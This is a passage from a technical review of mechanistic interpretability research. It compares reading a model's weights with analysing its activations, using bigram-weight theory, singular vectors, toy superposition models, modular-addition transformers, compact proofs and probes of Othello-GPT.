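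Transcoders help less than one might expect. If an MLP only rotates the plane that contains the curve, a transcoder can still divide the curve into segments and predict where each one goes. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that ordinary transcoders share some of the problems of SAEs. They also acknowledge that their argument isn't decisive, and point to the words "may be doomed" in the title.

One proposal is to split the weights into components directly, without decomposing the activations first. Goodfire's *Interpreting LM parameters* applies a method of this kind to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, somewhat larger than the models compared here. The method relies on ablation, removing components and running the model to see what changes, so it uses more than the weights alone.

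Another objection in the discussion applies to any analysis without data. Someone could understand every weight in a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. Language models are slightly easier because the tokenizer names the inputs and outputs, but a researcher who has only the weight arrays lacks those names.

### Word statistics in early weights

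Training can also store facts about the data in the weights. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the resulting weights in a simple model early in training. The model is a transformer with attention but no MLP and no learned embedding. Its residual stream has a separate dimension for every word in the vocabulary, and each layer has one attention matrix and one value matrix.

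The first training step shows where the formulas come from. When all the weights are zero, the model gives each of the |V| words in the vocabulary the same probability, 1/|V|. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, raises the weight from word i to word j if j follows i more often than this uniform guess predicts. With a learning rate of η, the weight changes by η times

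Bᵢⱼ = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i)/|V|

where P(i) is the frequency of word i and P(j | i) is how often j comes next. If "red" made up 1% of a text and "ball" followed it 12% of the time, the entry would be close to 0.0012 in a vocabulary of 3,000 words. After s steps the output matrix is approximately sηB, a scaled table of bigram frequencies.

The other matrices develop more slowly. The value matrix can affect the logits only through the output matrix, so it gets no useful training signal while the output matrix is zero. Its leading term is ΦᵀBᵀ times a factor proportional to η², where Φ records how often each word appears anywhere before another in the text. The attention matrix depends on both of the others, and its leading term is proportional to η⁴. Multiplying the value and output terms gives ΦᵀBᵀB. BᵀB has a large entry for two words that tend to follow the same words, as "happy" and "sad"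 do. Attending to "pond" therefore raises the logits for "fish", which often appears after "pond", and for words that can replace "fish".

The theorem requires very small initial weights, training on the whole dataset at every step, and few steps. For L layers and texts of T words, the number of layers can be at most √T/4, the learning rate must be at least 1/T, and

s ≤ (1/η) × min(5/(8√T), 1/(12L))

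Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of its 3,000 most common words and texts of 200 words. The guarantee covers only the first five steps at their smaller learning rate, 0.005, and no steps at the larger one, 0.05.

The formulas worked for much longer than that. Over 100 epochs (passes through the data) at the smaller rate, the cosine similarity between the learned and predicted matrices never fell below 0.998. At the larger rate, it was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. Matrices of this size have millions of entries, so chance can't explain such values. But the model was still early in training. Its loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to guessing evenly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 210.

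In this setting, reading the weights and counting words in the corpus give nearly the same answer. A researcher could recover the bigram table, up to a scale factor, from the output matrix without any text. However, every word has its own dimension here, so the setting avoids the shared dimensions that SVD handles poorly. The statistics also cover only pairs of words, so they leave out much of what a well-trained model learns.

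Im and colleagues found similar patterns in Pythia-1.4B, a far larger model with MLPs, several attention heads per layer and a compressed stream. They couldn't compare its matrices with the formulas directly, so they passed single tokens through the model and compared the resulting token-to-token correlations. The agreement was strong early in training, except in the first layer's attention weights. It then weakened gradually, starting in the earlier layers. Reading corpus statistics from weights will therefore probably work best on models that haven't trained for long.

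### Singular vectors and activation variance in trained models

The covariance example shows that a matrix's singular vectors can differ from the directions in which activations vary. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) measured how far they differ in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-8B, all much larger than the small transformers compared here.

One way to look for signs of learning uses only the weights. If the entries of a large m × n matrix, with m no larger than n, are random and have standard deviation σ, its singular values lie between σ√n(1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n(1 + √(m/n)). For example, a matrix with four times as many columns as rows should have all its singular values between 0.5 and 1.5 times σ√n. Values outside this range suggest that training has changed the matrix. For a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so only unusually large values can be detected.

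Staats and colleagues then ran the models on text and computed the covariance of the activations entering each matrix. For each input-side singular vector, they took the largest dot product with any eigenvector of that covariance (a PCA direction). In an MLP matrix from BERT, this overlap exceeded 0.5 for singular values both above and below the random range, and was much lower for values inside it. In the 768-dimensional stream, the best match by chance would typically be about 0.12.

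Query, key and value matrices also showed strong overlap at their largest singular values. The matrices that write the attention output back to the residual stream mostly did not, and their singular values stayed close to the random range. In Pythia, large singular directions began to align with the activations within the first 1,000 updates, but the smallest aligned only late in training.

Small singular values can matter, even though the matrix hardly responds along those directions. When Staats and colleagues removed singular values from Pythia in groups of 10%, removing the smallest group from the MLP matrices did more damage than removing groups from the middle. In BERT models fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions, removing the smallest values after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply, while removing them beforehand had little effect. The 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter*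 reports that removing values outside the random range raises perplexity (the exponential of the loss) far more than removing values inside it. An investigator who keeps only the top few singular vectors could therefore miss something important, especially in a fine-tuned model.

These results are good evidence that weights and activations share some directions. They are weaker evidence about whether the two methods rank those directions in the same order. In the example with W = diag(2, 1), the singular vectors and covariance eigenvectors have an overlap of 1 on both axes, yet the axis with the greatest variance is the one that W stretches less. PCA also returns no more directions than there are dimensions, so a match between singular vectors and PCA directions doesn't show that either corresponds to features in superposition. Testing that requires a model whose features are known. *Singular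 Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) reports robust alignment in one such model.

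## Experiments where the right answer is known

To check whether a method has found the right features, a researcher needs a model whose features are known in advance. One approach is to invent a list of features, generate artificial inputs from it and train a small network on them. Another is to train a transformer on arithmetic, where mathematics limits how the model could get its answers.

### Connections that nobody intended

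In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) go back to the network that demonstrated superposition in 2022. With W as the compressing matrix, its output for a list of features x is:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The 2022 work studied how the columns of W are arranged. Olah and colleagues study the product U = WᵀW, which contains a virtual weight from every input feature to every output feature. The network's task is to copy its input, so each feature should connect only to itself.

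The main model has 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active 2% of the time. U has 10,000 entries, and only the 100 on the diagonal are intended. The other 9,900 can't all be zero. If every column of W has length 1, the eigenvalues of U add up to 100, and at most 20 of them are nonzero. The squares of all the entries must then add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. The diagonal accounts for 100 of this, which leaves at least 400 for the unintended connections, or a typical size of at least 0.2 each.

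Olah and colleagues give two definitions of interference. In the first, interference is whatever U contains beyond an ideal matrix, which they obtain by training all the feature-to-feature weights directly, without the 20-dimensional bottleneck. In the second, they remove a single entry of U and measure how much the loss changes. In their tests, an entry counted as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. Both definitions need inputs, either to train the ideal matrix or to measure the loss.

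Training a second model with a different random seed also helps distinguish real weights from interference weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the interference weights became more structured, but they still didn't match between models. Comparing the two trained models takes no data, but training the second one does. The features also need to correspond across models, which is automatic here because they are numbered inputs.

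When the task is copying, real and interference weights differ fairly clearly in size. In Bricken and colleagues' language model, the two overlapped for a feature for base64 text, so Olah and colleagues looked for a small example with the same overlap. They replaced copying with a random sparse matrix of connections between 128 features and compressed it into 16 dimensions. Only about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections were intended, and some interference weights were as large as real ones. This is weak evidence about language models, because Olah and colleagues had to search for suitable settings and found none where the overlap lasted until training had converged.

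Olah and colleagues also tried four quick ways to guess which weights are real: the size of the weight, its average effect, its average effect with more credit for important targets, and how often it has an effect. An analyst without data can compute only the first. The guesses looked much more promising when scored by how much useful weight they kept than by how many real weights. Olah and colleagues call the note preliminary and ask readers to treat all of its claims with low confidence.

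One of its appendices describes a network with two groups of 100 features, where the two groups are never active at the same time. The weights between the groups varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. This is expected because a connection between features that are never active together doesn't increase the training loss. Someone who had only U, without the data, would see strong connections but couldn't tell that the features they connect are never active together.

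### Planting features for an attention head

Franco and colleagues added an attention head to the same kind of network to test whether the head's singular vectors match the planted features. Each token is a sum of features with random strengths. The head compares a query token r with a key token s by computing rᵀΩs, where Ω is its QK product, W_QᵀW_K. They chose which pairs of features should attract attention. The training loss combines errors in the attention pattern with errors in reconstructing the features, so training changes both the head and the feature directions.

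In the simplest run, 20 features shared 10 dimensions, and the head was trained to attend when the query contained feature 0 and the key contained feature 1. After training, Ω had one large singular value, with feature 0 as its left singular vector and feature 1 as its right one. These two features had also become perpendicular to all the others, which shared the remaining eight dimensions. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had 20 pairs to detect, and all 40 features in those pairs matched singular vectors.

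Singular vectors must be perpendicular, and features in superposition aren't. The singular vectors can still line up with the features that the head uses because those features move out of superposition. During training, the singular vectors tended to move first and the features followed, starting with the pair that mattered most to the attention loss.

The theory for a single pair keeps the features fixed and trains only the head. Let x₁ be the query feature and y₁ the key feature, and let Σ_X be the sum of xxᵀ over all query features, with Σ_Y defined in the same way for keys. The best head is

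Ω = α (Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

where α is a positive number. Its singular vectors therefore point along Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁, which usually differ from the features themselves. For example, suppose that the only query features are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then Σ_X⁻¹x₁ = (1, −0.75), which has a cosine of 0.8 with x₁ and is exactly perpendicular to x₂. The head avoids being misled by x₂, at the cost of a slightly worse match with x₁. The singular vector is the direction the head reads with, so it's closer to an SAE's encoder vector than to its decoder vector.

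The match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions, because Σ_X is then a multiple of the identity matrix and doesn't rotate x₁. Franco and colleagues also prove a bound for features that are nearly even. If Σ_X and Σ_Y each deviate from evenness by at most 5%, the cosine is at least 0.96. At 10% the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.62, and beyond about 11% the theorem gives no guarantee. The bound is conservative. The two features in the example deviate by 60%, and the cosine is still 0.8. But language models often have a few directions that many features share, so the theorem may not cover them.

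Another limitation is that the proof defines the target attention pattern with the same formula as the solution, then shows that training recovers it. The formula is a sensible choice because it gives the least-squares fit to a score of 1 for one pair and 0 for all others. A head in a language model has no such target and learns whatever attention pattern helps the model predict text.

A separate theorem covers how the features move when the head is fixed and overlap between features is penalised. A second pair then becomes perpendicular to the first, as long as this doesn't make the attention pattern worse.

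In further runs with four pairs, the cosines were close to 1.00 when each feature was active at least 7% of the time. At 4%, two of the four pairs no longer matched, and at 2% only the most important pair still matched. Franco and colleagues think the missing pairs occurred too rarely for the model to learn them. If so, they were not in the head for SVD to find. The results also depended on the balance between the two parts of the loss. At the two ends of the range they tried, the worst cosines were 0.32 and 0.62, so their description of the result as robust is somewhat overstated.

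They also gave a five-dimensional head up to ten feature pairs to detect. The most important pairs each had their own singular vector, while the least important all shared the last one. SVD can't separate the pairs that share a vector, but neither can the head, which may respond to a query feature from one pair and a key feature from another.

### A test for models whose features are unknown

In a real language model, there are no planted features to compare with singular vectors, so Franco and colleagues propose an indirect test. SVD splits the head's score into one term for each singular value:

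rᵀΩs = Σₖ (r·uₖ) σₖ (vₖ·s)

If the singular vectors match features, and a pair of tokens contains only a few features that the head responds to, only a few of these terms should be large. Franco and colleagues call this expected result sparse attention decomposition. Because softmax depends on differences between scores, the test first subtracts the average score of the other tokens.

They tested this on Pythia-160M with a prompt about two people, Simon and Andrew, in which the model must work out who receives a basketball. They examined twelve heads that earlier work had linked to this task. One to four terms usually accounted for a head's attention, and the number fell during training. The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values, which is another reason to keep those values. GPT-2 gave similar results.

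Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed the sparsity, so the singular values alone don't explain it. This is decent evidence that the singular vectors of these heads are special. It's weaker evidence that each one is a feature, because some other set of directions, not perpendicular to each other, might split the scores just as sparsely. The Pythia test also used only one prompt. It still requires data, because the weights supply the candidate directions but finding which ones a head is using takes text.

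### Scoring dictionaries against the weights

Researchers can also use known answers to test an SAE. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces a transformer in which the MLP's output is always the sum of a few vectors, one for each active neuron. These vectors can be read directly from the weights. The paper trains an SAE on the MLP's outputs and a transcoder on its inputs and outputs. For each true vector, it then finds the closest match in each dictionary.

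The transcoder's average cosine was 52.6% higher than the SAE's, and the SAE's reconstruction error was 3.8 times the transcoder's. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the SAE's average was at most about 0.66. For this model, reading the weights gives the exact answer, while an SAE trained on the activations gives a fairly rough one. The comparison favours the weights because the design makes single neurons the right units, which they usually aren't in an ordinary MLP.

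### Adding numbers on a circle

With arithmetic, the researcher knows which outputs are correct but still has to find out how the model produces them. In the best-known case, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with roughly 226,000 parameters to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. The input has three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. The model soon memorised the 30% of possible pairs used for training, but it took about 10,000 epochs to get the other pairs right, a delayed jump known as grokking.

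The method the model learned is easier to follow with a modulus of 5. The numbers 0 to 4 are spaced 72° apart around a circle, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Adding these angles gives 504°, which is the same position as 144°, where 2 is. This is the right answer because 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

The model represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, so it can't just add the angles. It can get the cosine of the sum by multiplying:

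cos(216° + 288°) = cos 216° cos 288° − sin 216° sin 288° = −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81

A similar formula gives the sine. The model then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum, which is 1 for the right answer. It can do the same on a second circle, where each step is 144 degrees, and add the scores:

| Possible answer | Score with steps of 72° | Score with steps of 144° | Total |
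|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The second circle widens the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong answer from 0.69 to 2.5. A second circle matters much more with a modulus of 113, because on any single circle the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1.

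Much of this is visible in the weights. Each of the embedding's 128 dimensions has 113 values, one for each number, and a Fourier transform splits these values into waves of different frequencies. Each frequency corresponds to a circle with a particular step. Nanda and colleagues found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were substantially present in the embedding. They then multiplied the unembedding by the MLP's output matrix to get the virtual weights from neurons to logits. These weights contained only five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduced the weights with an error of less than 0.55%. Later parts of the model made little use of the sixth frequency, so an analyst who looked only at the embedding would have counted one circle too many.

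These matrices show which waves go in and which come out, but not what the ReLU neurons do in between. To find that out, Nanda and colleagues ran the model and projected the activations onto the ten directions they had found in the weights. A multiple of the cosine or sine of the sum explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in each projection. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a quadratic formula in the waves of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

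Removing parts of the model gave further evidence for the ten directions found in the weights and activations. Keeping only those directions in the MLP's activations halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 you'd get by guessing evenly among 113 answers. In the logits, removing any of the five frequencies clearly worsened the loss, while removing all the others reduced it by 70%.

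Later studies found similar waves in other networks. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five frequencies held 98.5% of the squared size of a transformer's embedding for a modulus of 97, compared with roughly a tenth if the embedding were random. One of the five was frequency zero, a constant. In networks with only an MLP, five frequencies held about 75%. These figures come from one training run per architecture. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the waves in a recurrent network, and interventions on the network's weights confirmed that its accuracy depended on the waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows the Fourier components of the weights through training to explain how the waves arise.

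### One circle, two algorithms

Finding a circle in a model's embedding isn't enough to tell how the model uses it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A's attention was fixed to give every token the same weight. Both learned circular embeddings, but Model B used the multiplication method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, and Model A used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

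The Pizza algorithm averages the two embedding vectors instead of multiplying them. In the example with a modulus of 5, the point halfway between 3 (at 216°) and 4 (at 288°) is at 252°. Doubling that angle gives 504°, which is the same angle as 144°, so the answer is again 2. ReLU neurons can approximately double an angle because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value.

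The weakness of this method is that the midpoint can be close to the centre of the circle. For 3 + 4 it is 0.81 from the centre. For 0 + 2, which also equals 2, it is only 0.31 away, so the right answer gets a much weaker score. In general, the two methods give these logits for an answer c, where w is the angle of one step:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on the difference between the two inputs, so the methods make different predictions that a researcher can test. Zhong and colleagues used several measurements:

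| Measurement | What the Pizza predicts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance: how much the correct logit varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to all pairs | Low | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity: the cosine between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings | Near 100% | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embedding | Errors at certain differences | 91.4% | 100% |

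The most direct evidence was that, with only one circle left in Model A's embedding, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the model's logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

All of these measurements involve running the model. The experiment shows that finding the expected pattern in one matrix isn't enough to identify the algorithm. It doesn't prove that the weights are insufficient, since a more thorough reading of them might have distinguished the two methods. Anyone who knew that Model A's attention was fixed could already have ruled out multiplication by attention. Model A's embedding also contained three other circles that could reach only 16.7% accuracy by themselves, much like the sixth frequency in Nanda and colleagues' model.

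Zhong and colleagues then trained many models with attention partly fixed and partly free. Models with more free attention tended to learn the Clock, and wider models needed more of it. Many models learned neither the Clock nor the Pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer models had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, and among models with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the rest had embeddings shaped like a line or a more complicated curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. An analyst who expected circles would have been wrong about most of these models, even though they all solved the task.

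How different the Clock and the Pizza are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract method, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and together the frequencies leave only one. This is similar to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. The difference still matters for predicting where a model will make mistakes, because only the Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

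### When every input can be listed

Modular addition is a poor test of how well an analyst can manage without data, because an analyst who has never seen the training set can still generate every example in it. A modulus of 113 allows only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and a modulus of 59 allows 3,481, so any computer can run the model on all of them. Requiring the analysis to be data-free therefore doesn't restrict the analyst unless the stricter rule against running the model also applies.

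All inputs are also equally common. This removes the main difficulty from the earlier theory, where the weights didn't show which directions vary most on real text. When every number appears equally often, PCA on the embedding's activations is the same calculation as SVD on the embedding matrix with the average embedding subtracted. Some of the agreement between weights and activations in these models was therefore guaranteed.

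Experiments on modular addition show that a model's weights can be read correctly and how to check such a reading, but the checks relied on a complete list of inputs. Language has too many possible sequences to list, and they are far from equally common.

### Turning an analysis into a proof

Running a model on every possible input soon takes a lot of compute, even for tiny models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of the weights to avoid doing this. They trained 151 models with different seeds to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

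The weights of these models are easy to read. The QK table has one singular value of about 7,800, and the next is about 13. For the large one, the query side is almost constant and the key side rises with the size of the number, so every token attends most to the largest number. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input contains one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention. The OV table then copies whatever the head attends to. It is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs. SVD works very well here because the head needs only one feature, the size of a number.

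To turn this into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a model's weights. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the program. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but is the longest proof. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right whenever the smaller numbers before the last token are all the same, it's also right when they are mixed. This leaves only inputs with at most three different numbers to check.

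Still shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They treat the parts of the model that the analysis doesn't explain as if they always took their worst possible values. The results, averaged over the 151 models, were:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
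| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a one-direction approximation of the QK table | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the error in that approximation | 2 million | 31.6% |

The step from the first row to the second cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. After that, the guarantees get worse quickly because the analysis can prove less of the models' accuracy, which itself stays the same. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be better for models whose QK tables were closer to having a single direction, so researchers can use a proof to measure how faithful an analysis is.

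Proofs of this kind need a distribution of inputs but no actual text. Gross and colleagues assumed that all sequences are equally likely, and the guarantee would be different if some were more common. They couldn't find a shortcut for the OV table, so they had to multiply its matrices out in full.

The biggest obstacle was that small errors add up. The QK table is the product of several matrices, each of which is close to having one main direction. Gross and colleagues tried approximating each matrix separately, which introduced a small error each time. They couldn't rule out that these errors combined in the worst way, so their proof had to assume that they did. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too large to give a useful guarantee. They suspect that larger networks will often have the same problem, because there may be no short explanation for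 why the errors mostly cancel out.

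## Probes in models trained on games and hidden processes

Unlike the inputs to modular addition, the possible move sequences in a board game are far too numerous to list. But a short program can compute the correct board after any sequence, so a researcher can score a probe on every square.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million random legal games. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four, which are filled before play begins. Each token records where a disc was placed but not its colour, and the training data include neither the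 board nor the rules. The model has about 25 million parameters, within the size range covered here, but its eight layers make it deeper than the other small models.

After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any of the games that open with C5, about a quarter of the total. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

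Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network, but about 25% on the untrained one. They concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

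### Why "mine or yours" made the probe linear

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) recovered the board state with a linear probe. They replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. This raised the accuracy of their best linear probe from 75.0% to 99.6%.

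The reason is that a disc's colour depends on two facts together:

| | Black to move (t = 1) | White to move (t = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Disc is mine (s = 1) | Black | White |
| Disc is yours (s = −1) | White | Black |

Suppose the activations contain both s and t. A linear probe for black computes us + vt + c, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cells require u + v + c > 0 and −u − v + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. Adding the inequalities for the two white cells gives c < 0, so no linear probe can work. The same kind of contradiction showed that a sum of skip-trigrams can't solve the four-string language. The nonlinear probe succeeded because a hidden layer can combine s and t.

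A probe that could detect empty squares but not colour would also score about 75%. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so classifying all of those correctly and guessing the colour of the rest at random would give an accuracy of about 76%.

A researcher who tried only the obvious labels would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model. The board representation doesn't seem to be specific to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. Earlier work that Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* found linear board representations even in a model with one layer and one attention head, though deeper models had stronger ones.

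### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A long-standing objection to probes is that they can find information the model doesn't use. The activations might preserve enough of the move list for a powerful probe to compute the board itself. Probes' poor results on untrained networks count against this, but a better test is to change the model's representation of the board and check whether its predictions change to match.

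Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state. They then took the model's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of edit by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream at each layer.

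| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc, nonlinear probe (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour, linear direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, linear direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Subtract the direction for "this disc was just flipped" | 1.69 | 0.49 |

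The most convincing test uses boards that legal play cannot reach. In legal play, the state of one square is correlated with the states of many others, so an edit could work by changing something that usually accompanies the disc. The model was never trained on unreachable boards, but it still predicted the moves that would be legal on them.

These results answer the objection for the board, but they don't show that the model always depends on its board representation. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. An empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up, so the model may have a simpler rule for the endgame. Editing the board representation still worked at that stage, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, which suggests that the model uses both the board and a simpler rule.

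A readable board also doesn't guarantee consistent predictions. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a study of an Othello-GPT trained on championship games instead of random ones. That model could predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had already done worse on their championship model, with errors of at least 9.4%.

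Cao and colleagues' own results still face the objection, because they didn't edit the activations to test whether the model uses the information they found there, and they leave causal claims to later work. Their linear probes on the random-game model distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and tell apart three ways of breaking the rules. Cao and colleagues also detect illegal moves without labels, using a score based on the distance between the activations at consecutive moves. Given one illegal and one legal move, this score ranks the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, or about 75% when it is computed from SAE features, using the best of eight SAE types.

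### How SAEs score on board games

Board games also provide known correct answers for evaluating SAEs, which are trained without labels. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and more than 500 on a chess model of the same design, and scored them in two ways.

Coverage takes each property, such as "a knight on F3", and finds the single SAE feature that predicts it best, as measured by F1. A feature's F1 is high only if it is active on most positions with the property and few without it. Coverage is the average of these best F1 scores over all properties. Reconstruction can combine several features. It predicts a piece on a square whenever there is an active feature that is at least 95% reliable for that piece, then scores the predictions across the whole board.

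| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, untrained model | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Best SAE, trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The untrained models score far lower than the trained ones here, unlike in many of the automated interpretability tests by Heap and colleagues. Checking results against known answers is a stricter test than checking whether they have a readable description.

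The gap between coverage and reconstruction matters more for comparisons with the weights. The SAEs captured most of the board, but they seldom had a single feature for a single square. A typical feature might respond to a disc on C4 only when certain neighbouring squares are also occupied, so it takes several features to cover every case. If a weight analysis found the plain "C4" direction, that direction might be the one the model uses and still not match any SAE feature well.

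Othello is a poor fit for SAEs because every square has a state at every move, so many properties are present at once. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the number of active features sometimes approached 128 in an Othello model with 128 dimensions. By comparison, Bricken and colleagues' SAEs typically had 10 to 20 active features on a layer of 512 neurons.

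### Board directions in the weights

Once a probe has found a direction for each square, a researcher can look for the weights that write that direction and the weights that read it. Nanda and colleagues looked for the weights that write "empty". A square stops being empty when someone plays there and never becomes empty again, so the model only has to record which tokens have appeared. They multiplied the embedding of each move by the OV product of every head in the first layer, then compared the results with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. The best match had an average cosine of −0.862 across the 60 squares. Two random directions in 512 dimensions almost never have a cosine above 0.2 or below −0.2. The negative sign is expected because the head writes "played" and the probe reads "empty".

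Probing the activations confirmed this interpretation. A probe for empty squares was right 76.8% of the time before the first attention layer and 98.9% immediately after it.

To find weights that read the board, *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) computes the cosine between each MLP neuron's weights and the probe direction for "my colour" on each square, and counts the neurons above 0.2. If the residual stream has 512 dimensions, as in Li and colleagues' model, chance would produce less than one match across all 64 squares in a layer of 2,048 neurons. But 0.2 is a low bar for claiming that a neuron represents a particular square, because a neuron that read 25 perpendicular directions equally would have a cosine of 0.2 with each.

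To find the rule that each neuron follows, Singh and colleagues fitted small decision trees that predict the neuron's activation from the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule is that one square is empty, the next has an opponent's disc and the one after that has the player's own, which makes a move on the first square legal. Singh and colleagues also used the probe directions to read from the weights which squares each neuron responds to. The most important squares in the trees matched this reading better than the squares identified by two simpler methods.

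They then set the neurons for one such pattern to zero. Outside the middle of the board, this cut the move's probability to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76% of positions where another pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but the effect was usually partial, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

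All of these analyses use weights to explain directions that probes had already found. None of the studies tested whether the same directions could have been found from the weights alone. The "empty" direction is the best candidate, because the vectors that the first-layer heads write can be computed from the weights alone and the tokens are the names of squares. An analyst who knew the game could notice that a head records every move and guess that the record is used to track which squares are empty.

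"Mine" and "yours" are much harder to find this way. A disc's owner depends on every capture since a player placed it, and the model computes it through several MLPs, so no single product of matrices links a move to the owner. An analyst with only the weights could multiply a layer-5 neuron's output weights by the unembedding to see which moves it promotes directly. The neuron's input weights would still be 512 unlabeled numbers, with no easy way to tell that they describe a row of discs.

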